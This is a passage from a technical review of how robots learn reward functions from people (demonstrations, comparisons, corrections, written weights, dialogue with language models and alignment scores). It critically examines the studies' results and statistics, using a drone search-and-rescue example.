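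Letting people answer "about equal" helps when two options are close. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer with a parameter for the smallest difference a person can notice. At the value they used, someone comparing two equally good paths would give this answer 46 per cent of the time. In simulations, the extra option reduced wrong answers under both criteria.

### How much one demonstration is worth

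In simulations, researchers know the true weights, so they can measure reward accuracy directly. Both DemPref papers measure it as the average cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and the vectors in the belief, which is 1 when they all point the same way.

Palan and colleagues simulated driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons was as accurate as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing and, early on, for driving, but worse for the arm. They attribute the arm result to poorer demonstrations, which made the belief too confident about the wrong weights, and they recommend using one demonstration.

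The demonstration should also come first. It provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can ask better questions after seeing it. Bıyık and colleagues present this as a theorem, although their proof seems to hold only for a single question. With several questions, the robot picks each one for its immediate gain, and the resulting sequence can be worse overall than another. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than adding it after the questions.

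### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues also compared DemPref with Bayesian IRL in a trial with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each participant taught a seven-joint Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. For IRL, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison queries. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated person would teach both systems about equally well.

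The participants then watched the arm perform the task in a slightly different setting. They judged that it did better after learning with DemPref than after IRL, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). After IRL, the arm often did not try to reach the goal, because IRL had given too much weight to avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test settings.

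Many participants had trouble with the keyboard, so an interface that made demonstrating easier might have narrowed the gap. The trial also can't show how well either method learns personal preferences, because everyone had the same instructions about what the arm should do.

DemPref was not significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The software took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or about 11 minutes for 15 queries, and several participants complained about the wait. Palan and colleagues report that training took about 30 minutes of a person's time, more than a rescuer has before take-off. A drone system could save some of this time by preparing pairs of flights before any incident, since the positions of trails and streams are already known. Flights through a newly sketched area would still need new calculations.

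In their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues avoided most of the waiting by choosing from 500,000 random queries whose features they had already calculated. They compared information gain with volume removal in two simulated tasks with 15 people and on the physical arm with 12. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions easier to answer in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulated tasks, they also found fewer of the information-gain pairs indistinguishable and preferred the behaviour learned from information gain.

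These results support using information gain to choose the questions. They don't show how the improved DemPref performs against IRL, because the trial that compared DemPref with IRL used volume removal.

### When to stop asking

DemPref can also stop the robot from asking questions that are no longer worth asking. The designer sets an information-gain threshold for each query, and the robot stops when no available query would exceed its threshold. In the trail example, asking about the streamside trail a second time would gain only 0.18 bits. If the threshold is 0.2 bits for every question and no other question would exceed it, the robot stops after one answer.

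The cost is hard to set because a designer has to express a person's time or patience in bits. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues based the cost on how hard a comparison is to interpret. It is lower when the two paths differ mainly in one feature, which addresses the complaint from the earlier trial. They found that the rule stopped close to the best moment for simulated users, but they did not test it with people.

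### Choosing what kind of question to ask

DemPref always collects demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot choose the kind of query each time. The robot finds the most informative query of each kind, divides its information gain by the logarithm of the effort needed to answer it, and asks the query with the highest result.

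| Kind of query | What the person does | What the answer implies | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shows a path from the robot's current state | This path is better than all others from there | 20 |
| Correction | Changes the robot's path | The new path is better than the robot's | 15 |
| Comparison | Picks one of two paths | The chosen path is better than the other | 10 |
| Yes or no | Approves or rejects one path | Yes favours this path over the others, and no favours the others | 5 |

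When Fitzgerald and colleagues ignored cost, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, as DemPref does. In a spacecraft-landing task, it occasionally went back to demonstrations. In an abstract task where demonstrations were not available, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries, then for comparisons once its estimate of the weights was good enough for fine distinctions to matter.

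With the costs included, the robot asked more yes-or-no questions. It asked them at the start in one task, in the middle in another, and throughout the landing task.

The robot's situation also affects the choice. A demonstration from a new starting point can be very informative, but a second one from the same point will probably repeat the first. INQUIRE's advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same state. On average across the tasks, it learned more accurate weights than either robots limited to one kind of query or a version of DemPref with three demonstrations.

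These results come from a simulated teacher who always gave the best answer. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that people make different mistakes with different kinds of query. A clumsy demonstration is still partly right, but pressing the wrong button reverses a yes-or-no answer. INQUIRE assumes the same reliability for every kind of query, so with real people it might ask too many yes-or-no questions.

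The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. Suppose a demonstration would provide 1.2 bits and take 20 minutes, while a yes-or-no answer would provide 0.8 bits and take 5 minutes. The scores are 0.40 and 0.50, so the robot asks the yes-or-no question. If the designer enters the same times in seconds, the scores become 0.17 and 0.14, and the robot asks for the demonstration. Dividing by the cost instead of its logarithm would avoid this.

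The costs in the table are only examples, and Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure them. The DemPref trial gives a rough check. At these costs, its five demonstrations for IRL total 100, and its one demonstration and 15 comparisons total 170. Participants did not rate the two significantly differently for ease, even with the long waits between comparisons. The trial was too small to show that they took equal effort, and it has no separate rating for each kind of query. The effort probably also depends on the equipment. Guiding an arm by hand may be quicker than steering it with a keyboard, and a rescuer can tap yes or no much faster than they can watch two simulated flights.

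### Corrections by hand

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes a person teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person guides the arm through the whole task, later pushes it to correct it when it holds the leg at the wrong angle, and finally ranks several of its attempts. The person can give these inputs in any order, and the robot can also ask for a ranking that would reduce its uncertainty.

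The method turns all three inputs into comparisons. For a demonstration, the software makes slightly deformed copies of the path and trains neural networks to give the original a higher reward than the copies. Corrections work the same way, so the robot needs no list of features and no calculation over every possible path. However, the method relies on the person's movement being better than the nearby alternatives. If an unsteady hand moves the chair leg off course, some of the copies may be better than the original, and the networks will then learn to give the worse path a higher reward.

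Participants in a user study preferred working with this system to working with earlier methods that learn to imitate people from several kinds of input. The system suits a robot arm within the person's reach. A drone operator would have to make the same kind of correction on a screen, by dragging part of the planned route.

### Yes or no from the surface

Underwater robots can send very little data because they communicate by sound. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) describes an exploring robot that takes many more images than it can send. It sends selected images to a scientist, who says only whether each one is interesting. The robot's reward is the number of interesting images it collects.

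Learning to recognize interesting pictures from raw pixels could take hundreds of answers. The robot therefore summarizes each image as a mixture of a few visual themes, such as kinds of terrain or animals, which it discovers without labels. It uses the scientist's answers to learn how interesting each mixture is, and it predicts which themes it will find along each possible route. It keeps exploring while it waits for a reply.

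To choose the next image, the robot estimates how much its plan would improve if it knew the answer:

value of asking = average over both answers of (reward of the new best route − reward of the current route)

The robot calculates both rewards as if it already had the answer. Suppose one route passes ten patches of sponge, each with a 60 per cent chance of being interesting, and another passes ten patches of bare rock, each with a 40 per cent chance. The robot plans to visit the sponges. If the scientist rejected a picture of a sponge, the chance for each sponge patch would fall to, say, 20 per cent. The robot would then switch to the rock and expect four interesting images instead of two. A rejection has a 40 per cent chance, and approval would not change the plan, so asking the question adds an expected 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 interesting images.

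The robot may be more uncertain about a jellyfish it photographed earlier. But if it expects no jellyfish on either route, the answer would not change the plan, so the question has no value. A method that selects the most uncertain image would still ask about the jellyfish.

Choosing questions by information gain can waste a question in the same way. The question about the streamside trail provides 0.66 bits of information about the weights. But if the drone can fly only the original trail route or the stream route, it will take the trail route whatever the answer. The question becomes useful if the drone will later use the same weights in a valley with a meadow.

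Jamieson and colleagues found that, in some simulated environments, their criterion collected up to 17 per cent more reward per mission than the next best one. The criterion considers only the routes the robot can currently plan, so it would ignore the jellyfish even if a large group of them lived just beyond the area whose contents the robot can predict.

### More kinds of input for the same effort

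Recent work has looked more closely at what each kind of input adds to the others. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. A rating is a score on a short scale, and a stop is when the person halts the robot because its behaviour has become too bad. A neural network estimates the average reward and the uncertainty for each state or action, and a separate formula gives the probability of each kind of input under that reward.

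Someone has to set or estimate how noisy each kind of input is, and this largely determines its influence. The designer doesn't have to decide separately how much a rating should count compared with a demonstration.

Combining all four kinds of input gave excellent results in three small grid worlds, but it also used more data, with 385 inputs in total (one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops). Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every method received 64 inputs in total. In the table, 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 is that of random behaviour.

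| Grid world | Best single kind, 64 inputs | Best pair, 64 inputs | All four, 64 inputs | All four, 385 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Sparse reward | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Trap | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 | 95.3 |

With the same number of inputs, combining all four kinds of input did worse than the best pair in every grid, and worse than the best single kind in two of them. The mix did better in three control tasks, coming close to the best result in each. An interface for sparse input should therefore probably offer two well-chosen kinds instead of all of them. However, the test counts a demonstration and a press of a stop button as one input each.

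Combining types of feedback protects against some mistakes. When simulated people gave much noisier comparisons, ratings or stops than the model assumed, the combination kept at least 90 per cent of its performance in two of the grids. Noisy demonstrations cut its performance to 38 per cent in one grid and 50 per cent in the other. People may struggle to give a good demonstration, so this is a concern for any method that begins with one, as DemPref does. All the feedback was synthetic, so the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

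The best kind of input also depends on how much a person will give. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops from a teacher who makes no mistakes. With five inputs of each kind in a small grid, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one implies that many other paths are worse.

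With unlimited inputs, comparisons ruled out the most candidate rewards. Demonstrations show only the best path from each starting point, whereas comparisons can rank all the other paths too. For example, if the best route always follows a trail, no demonstration will show whether the person prefers roads to streams, but one comparison can.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited input may not identify the reward if it all comes from one environment. Their algorithm therefore first selects a few environments that reveal different things about the reward, then selects inputs within them. They tested it on 50 grid layouts and 50 layouts with lava, holding back ten of each for testing. Policies trained on the inferred reward were optimal or nearly optimal in the new layouts. The same number of inputs drawn at random from the training layouts did worse. With demonstrations, the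 algorithm needed only about five layouts.

The algorithm can select so well because its teacher already knows the true reward. A robot would have to choose using its current belief, as DemPref does. But it can still ask about different environments, because a comparison query doesn't have to concern the place where the robot is working. If the southern valley has no meadow, the drone's software could show the operator two flights over a valley that has one.

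## Setting the reward directly: weights, dialogue and visual tools

The operator could also skip the questions and choose the weights by hand. Engineers who use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and collecting reward, usually work this way. They write some weights, train the program, watch what it does and adjust them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined this practice and, according to Muslimani and colleagues, whose team includes Booth and Knox, showed that practitioners struggle to write a good reward even for a tiny task. Muslimani and colleagues add that judging a reward by watching a trained program can tailor the reward to one learning algorithm or one environment.

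### Four numbers on a small grid

The tiny task takes place on a four-by-four grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The program is hungry whenever it did not eat in the previous step. It can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, and the best policy does so for about 96.

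The reward consists of four numbers, apparently one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Muslimani and colleagues took rewards that practitioners had written for the 2023 study, and variants of them, and trained programs on each using three learning algorithms.

| Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Average steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
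| −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 | 10 | 51.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 49.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 30.8 |
| −0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |

The last two rewards give the program points for being hungry as long as it isn't thirsty, so it can probably keep earning points by staying near the water. They look sensible because being only hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty. Every reward in the comparison with a positive number in the second column led to fewer than two steps without hunger, and all the others led to about 30 or more.

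### A written reward as evidence

If people write rewards this unreliably, a robot should not take them literally. Like Jeon and colleagues, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence only about the places its author had in mind. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, give its model of the designer:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the flights that the written weights produce in the training environments)

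This is the noisy choice model again. Suppose a designer tests a drone in a valley with a trail and a meadow but no lake. The drone can fly over three cells of trail or three of meadow, and meadow is worth 0. The designer writes a weight of 1 for trails and leaves the lake weight at 0. If half of the rewards the designer might have written lead the drone along the trail, and β = 1, the belief about the true weights changes as follows.

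| True trail weight | True lake weight | Chance of writing a reward that leads along the trail | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 25% | 48% |
| 1 | −5 | 95% | 25% | 48% |
| −1 | 0 | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| −1 | −5 | 5% | 25% | 2% |

The written reward almost determines the trail weight but leaves the lake weight as uncertain as before, with an average of −2.5. In another valley, a shortcut over one lake cell would save time worth 1. A drone that uses the written lake weight of 0 will cross the lake, while one that uses the average will go around it.

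This caution depends on the prior. If the true lake weight were equally likely to be 5 or −5, the average would be 0 and the drone would take the shortcut, unless its planner penalized risk.

Inverse reward design makes the robot careful in unfamiliar places, but the designer still has to discover the missing lake. In He and Dragan's method, the robot looks for such places during development. It samples candidate environments, estimates how much a reward written for each one would reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and shows the designer the most informative one, which in the example would be a valley with a lake. The designer then revises the reward, either for all the environments so far or only for the new one. DemPref uses the same information gain criterion to choose comparison queries, but here the robot presents a whole environment and the designer responds with a reward.

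They tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and traffic cones, with a reward of six weighted features. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than random environments or those with the most closely packed obstacles (p < 0.05). Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

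Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The researchers counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards written with the proposed environments caused the fewest on average, although the main text gives no significance test. The experts also gave high edge-case ratings to some scenes that broke none of the rules, such as near misses, which a checklist of violations would not have caught.

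The method needs a simulator and many candidate environments, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward in each environment. A rescue team could do this work in the off-season but could hardly do it at the command post.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Designers also need a way to tell whether a revised reward is better before they train anything with it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the order in which a reward ranks some behaviours with a person's own ranking:

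score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and people's ranking agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

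To fix the ranking, the designer has to lower the value of a crash below −90. Any value below −90 gives a score of 1, so the score can't distinguish −91 from −10,000. But rankings of gambles can show something about how strong a preference is, unlike the rankings of terrain. If someone would accept a 10 per cent risk of crashing but not a 20 per cent risk, the value they place on a crash is between −90 and −40.

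The score does not change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds a potential-based shaping term, provided the behaviours all start from the same place or the same mix of places. It also doesn't need many behaviours. On the hunger task, scores from 12 recordings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200.

### Picking the better of two rewards

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between two ready-made rewards for the hunger task. They first saw an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. Everyone made four choices in each of three conditions. The third condition added a plot with a line for each recording, connecting its place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward's ranking.

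| Measure | Rewards only | With the score | With the score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the reward that trained better programs | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time, apparently in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

Compared with the first condition, the p-values for the score alone and the score with the plot are 0.01 and 0.006 for success, 0.003 and 0.02 for workload, and 0.04 and 0.07 for time. Muslimani and colleagues corrected for multiple tests and call the differences in success and workload significant, but not those in time. Their conclusions follow if the correction covered the two comparisons for each measure, which lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.025. If it had covered all six tests, the limit would be about 0.008, and only the workload result for the score alone and the success result for the score with the plot would be significant.

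The task also made the score look especially useful, because the expert's ranking came from the number of steps without hunger and the researchers judged the chosen rewards by the same number. A participant could do well by picking whichever reward had the higher score, without understanding either reward. The times also don't include the work of ranking the 12 recordings, which a real expert would have to do first.

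The plot added little to the score in these measurements, but 73 per cent of participants liked the condition with the plot best. One participant said the plot showed which recordings the reward had ranked wrongly. It may therefore help people more when they are repairing a reward than when they are choosing one.

### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners repaired rewards by tuning eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had compared 148 pairs of recordings, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change, all the participants saw the reward of every recording, but only six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained programs with each person's final weights.

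| Group | Share of landings on the pad, by person | Average | Workload | Average rounds of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the score (6 people) | 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17%, 0% | 63% | 2.81 | 44 |
| Without the score (5 people) | 99%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% | 4.07 | 50 |

Muslimani and colleagues report significant results for both landings (p = 0.042) and workload (p = 0.018), but they used one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double the values to about 0.083 and 0.036. The reduction in workload would still be significant, but the improvement in landings would not, even though it looks large. If one more person in the group without the score had found good weights, the difference in landings would have been considerably smaller.

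Some participants set weights that rewarded the wrong behavior. Two, one in each group, gave the wrong sign to the distance from the pad and so rewarded the spacecraft for moving away. Another gave a positive reward for crashing. None of their programs ever landed on the pad.

A good score didn't guarantee success either. One person reached 0.73 by rewarding only a safe landing and setting the other seven weights to zero, but the programs landed on the pad only 17 per cent of the time. Such a reward ranks finished flights well but gives an untrained program nothing to learn from until it happens to land. Another person scored 0.62, yet the programs landed on the pad every time. A planner that can simulate flights in advance may have less trouble, but it can still miss a reward that is many moves away.

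After dozens of rounds of tuning, one may ask why a person should tune at all when the expert's comparisons already exist. The researchers therefore also trained a reward directly on the 148 comparisons. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function that an algorithm can maximize:

score of one comparison = tanh(α × (reward of the preferred recording − reward of the other))

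The learned weights led to landings on the pad 70 per cent of the time, close to the 63 per cent for people who had the score and significantly better than the 20 per cent for people who did not. Fitting the noisy choice model to the same comparisons gave 50 per cent, which was not significantly different from 70 per cent (p = 0.29). The landing task's standard reward gave 100 per cent, so on average neither the people nor the algorithms came close to the best available weights.

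Soft-TAC differs from the noisy choice model mainly in how it handles answers that contradict the current reward. Suppose the current reward favours the recording the person rejected by 5 points. That comparison has 99 per cent of its maximum influence on the reward under the noisy choice model, but only about 0.02 per cent under Soft-TAC with α = 1, so Soft-TAC practically ignores it. This protects against slips, but if the reward is badly wrong at the start, the algorithm may also ignore correct answers. RINAO's allowance for accidental points has the same drawback.

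### Talking through what a word means

Most people can explain why they dislike something, even though they can't write weights or judge a plot of rankings. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a chat system around such explanations in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. In their first study, 21 people taught the system what "respectful" means on a small farm where four agents each own an orchard.

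The system first groups a large pool of recordings by similarity and shows one from each group. The user writes one to three sentences on whether the agent behaved respectfully. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then predicts which features the user cares about and suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up rubbish or takes its neighbours' apples. The user can accept or reject these and reconsider their earlier answers. Finally, the user gives feedback on recordings that are hard for the system to classify. The reward is the language model itself, which takes the conversation and a text version of a new recording as input and outputs 1 for respectful or 0 for not.

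The baseline was the same language model given only the user's first explanations. In a second study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should choose between two unavoidable accidents. The researchers compared the model's answers with 20 labels from each person. For the first study they used balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and for the second they used ordinary accuracy.

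| Method | "Respectful" farming | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from the person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from everyone | 48% | 77% |

The advantage over the baseline is clear in the first study (p = 0.002). Blair and colleagues also call it significant in the second, where the p-value is 0.05, exactly at the usual threshold. In the car study, both neural networks did much better than the dialogue, although they write in a figure caption that the dialogue consistently outperforms the other approaches.

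Reflection may not explain all of the gain over the baseline. The full system also had the user's answers about difficult recordings, which the baseline lacked. People labelled the test recordings after the dialogue, and many said it had changed their idea of respect, so the baseline had to predict their new opinions from explanations of their earlier views.

The dialogue needs few examples but takes longer than labelling, averaging 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. People labelled 50 recordings in about 14 and 12 minutes respectively, so 30 labels would take roughly eight and seven minutes. For the car, labelling was faster and more accurate. The dialogue was worth the extra time only where people disagreed about what mattered, as they did about respect. Participants judged respect by 12 different features, and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everybody's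 labels did no better than chance at judging respect.

Some features depended on order, such as whether the agent picked up rubbish before it took an apple. A language model that reads a whole recording can detect this order, which a fixed sum of map features cannot capture. The studies did not test how an agent trained on the resulting reward would behave.

### From a sentence to a reward program

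A language model can also write the reward as a computer program, which a planner can evaluate much faster than a conversation. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for instructions about order. In one task, an agent has to deliver all the supplies in a disaster area. Its instructions are to finish one type of supply before starting another, and to avoid danger zones while carrying something.

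An ordinary reward can't express the first instruction unless the state records what the agent delivered last. The method, L2HR, therefore generates a high-level reward, which scores the choice of the next subtask given the previous one, and a low-level reward, which scores each action given the current subtask. With the same structure, a drone could carry out "check the campsite, then follow the stream", an instruction that RINAO cannot record.

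GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each task. The software discarded those that did not run, trained agents on the rest and kept the rewards whose agents completed the task. The baseline also used GPT-4o, but to write a single ordinary reward. The table gives the share of the remaining rewards whose agents followed the instructions as well as possible.

| Task | Two-level reward | Single reward |
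|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 69% | 13% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | 63% | 0% |
| Chopping salad ingredients in a given order | 93% | 10% |

These percentages leave out every reward that failed earlier. For the supplies, 69 per cent apparently means nine of 13, so only nine of the original 24 rewards produced the behaviour in the instructions, compared with 13 of 24 for the salad.

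Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people, half for the supplies and half for the salad, to watch videos and rate from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the written instructions. The two-level rewards scored 4.64 overall for the supplies, against 3.46 for the single reward, and 4.47 against 1.70 for the salad. Because the researchers supplied the instructions to the raters, the study doesn't show whether an instruction captured what the person who wrote it wanted.

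Ray and colleagues expect that operators would still have to review the output of a generative model in a system like RINAO, and these results support that expectation. Only 54 per cent of the two-level rewards that completed the supply task received a perfect overall rating from every rater. The automatic checks could not have identified the rest, because they test whether the program runs and the task gets done, but not whether the operator's other wishes are met.

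The errors can also be hard to see in the program. In the egg task, the agent was told to stay away from a stool on its way to pick up or deliver an egg. The single rewards penalized closeness to the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, so it walked past the stool anyway. An operator would notice this by watching the agent, but might miss it when reading the code.

Training two dozen agents before each search would take too long, and Qian and colleagues recommend their approach for instructions that stay the same over many uses. A drone with an online planner could skip the training and show the operator a reward map within seconds. But each subtask would need its own map, so the operator would have to check several maps instead of one.

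### Comparing groups

Watching agents takes time, so it helps to get several preferences from each viewing. Muslimani and colleagues tested this with the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. Experts watched 79 recorded races in 21 groups, mostly of three or five, and ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid. The rankings gave 118 comparisons, which the software used to fit the weights for overtaking and collisions. Cars trained on the aggressive reward tried to overtake more often, collided more often and finished higher than those trained on the timid one. All three differences were statistically significant.

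A *groupwise comparison* lets a person rank one whole set of behaviours above another. If the operator drags five of ten flights into a "better" box, the software can record 25 comparisons, because each flight in the box is preferred to each flight outside it. However, there are only 252 ways to choose five flights out of ten, so the choice carries at most eight bits of information. It can replace eight well-chosen pairwise questions, but not 25. The operator would watch ten flights instead of 16, which helps if ten flights fit on one screen and still look different from one another.

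As with feature traces, the number of comparisons can overstate how much information a data set contains. For a simulated robot arm, Muslimani and colleagues turned about 159 ratings per person into an average of 9,900 comparisons. If the rating scale had ten levels, the ratings could contain at most about 530 bits. For a simulated hopping robot, between 113 and 157 ratings per person became about 5,700 comparisons. Robots trained on the resulting rewards scored about 1,000, compared with 2,500 for robots trained on the standard reward. Some of that gap may be due to raters wanting the robot to hop differently.
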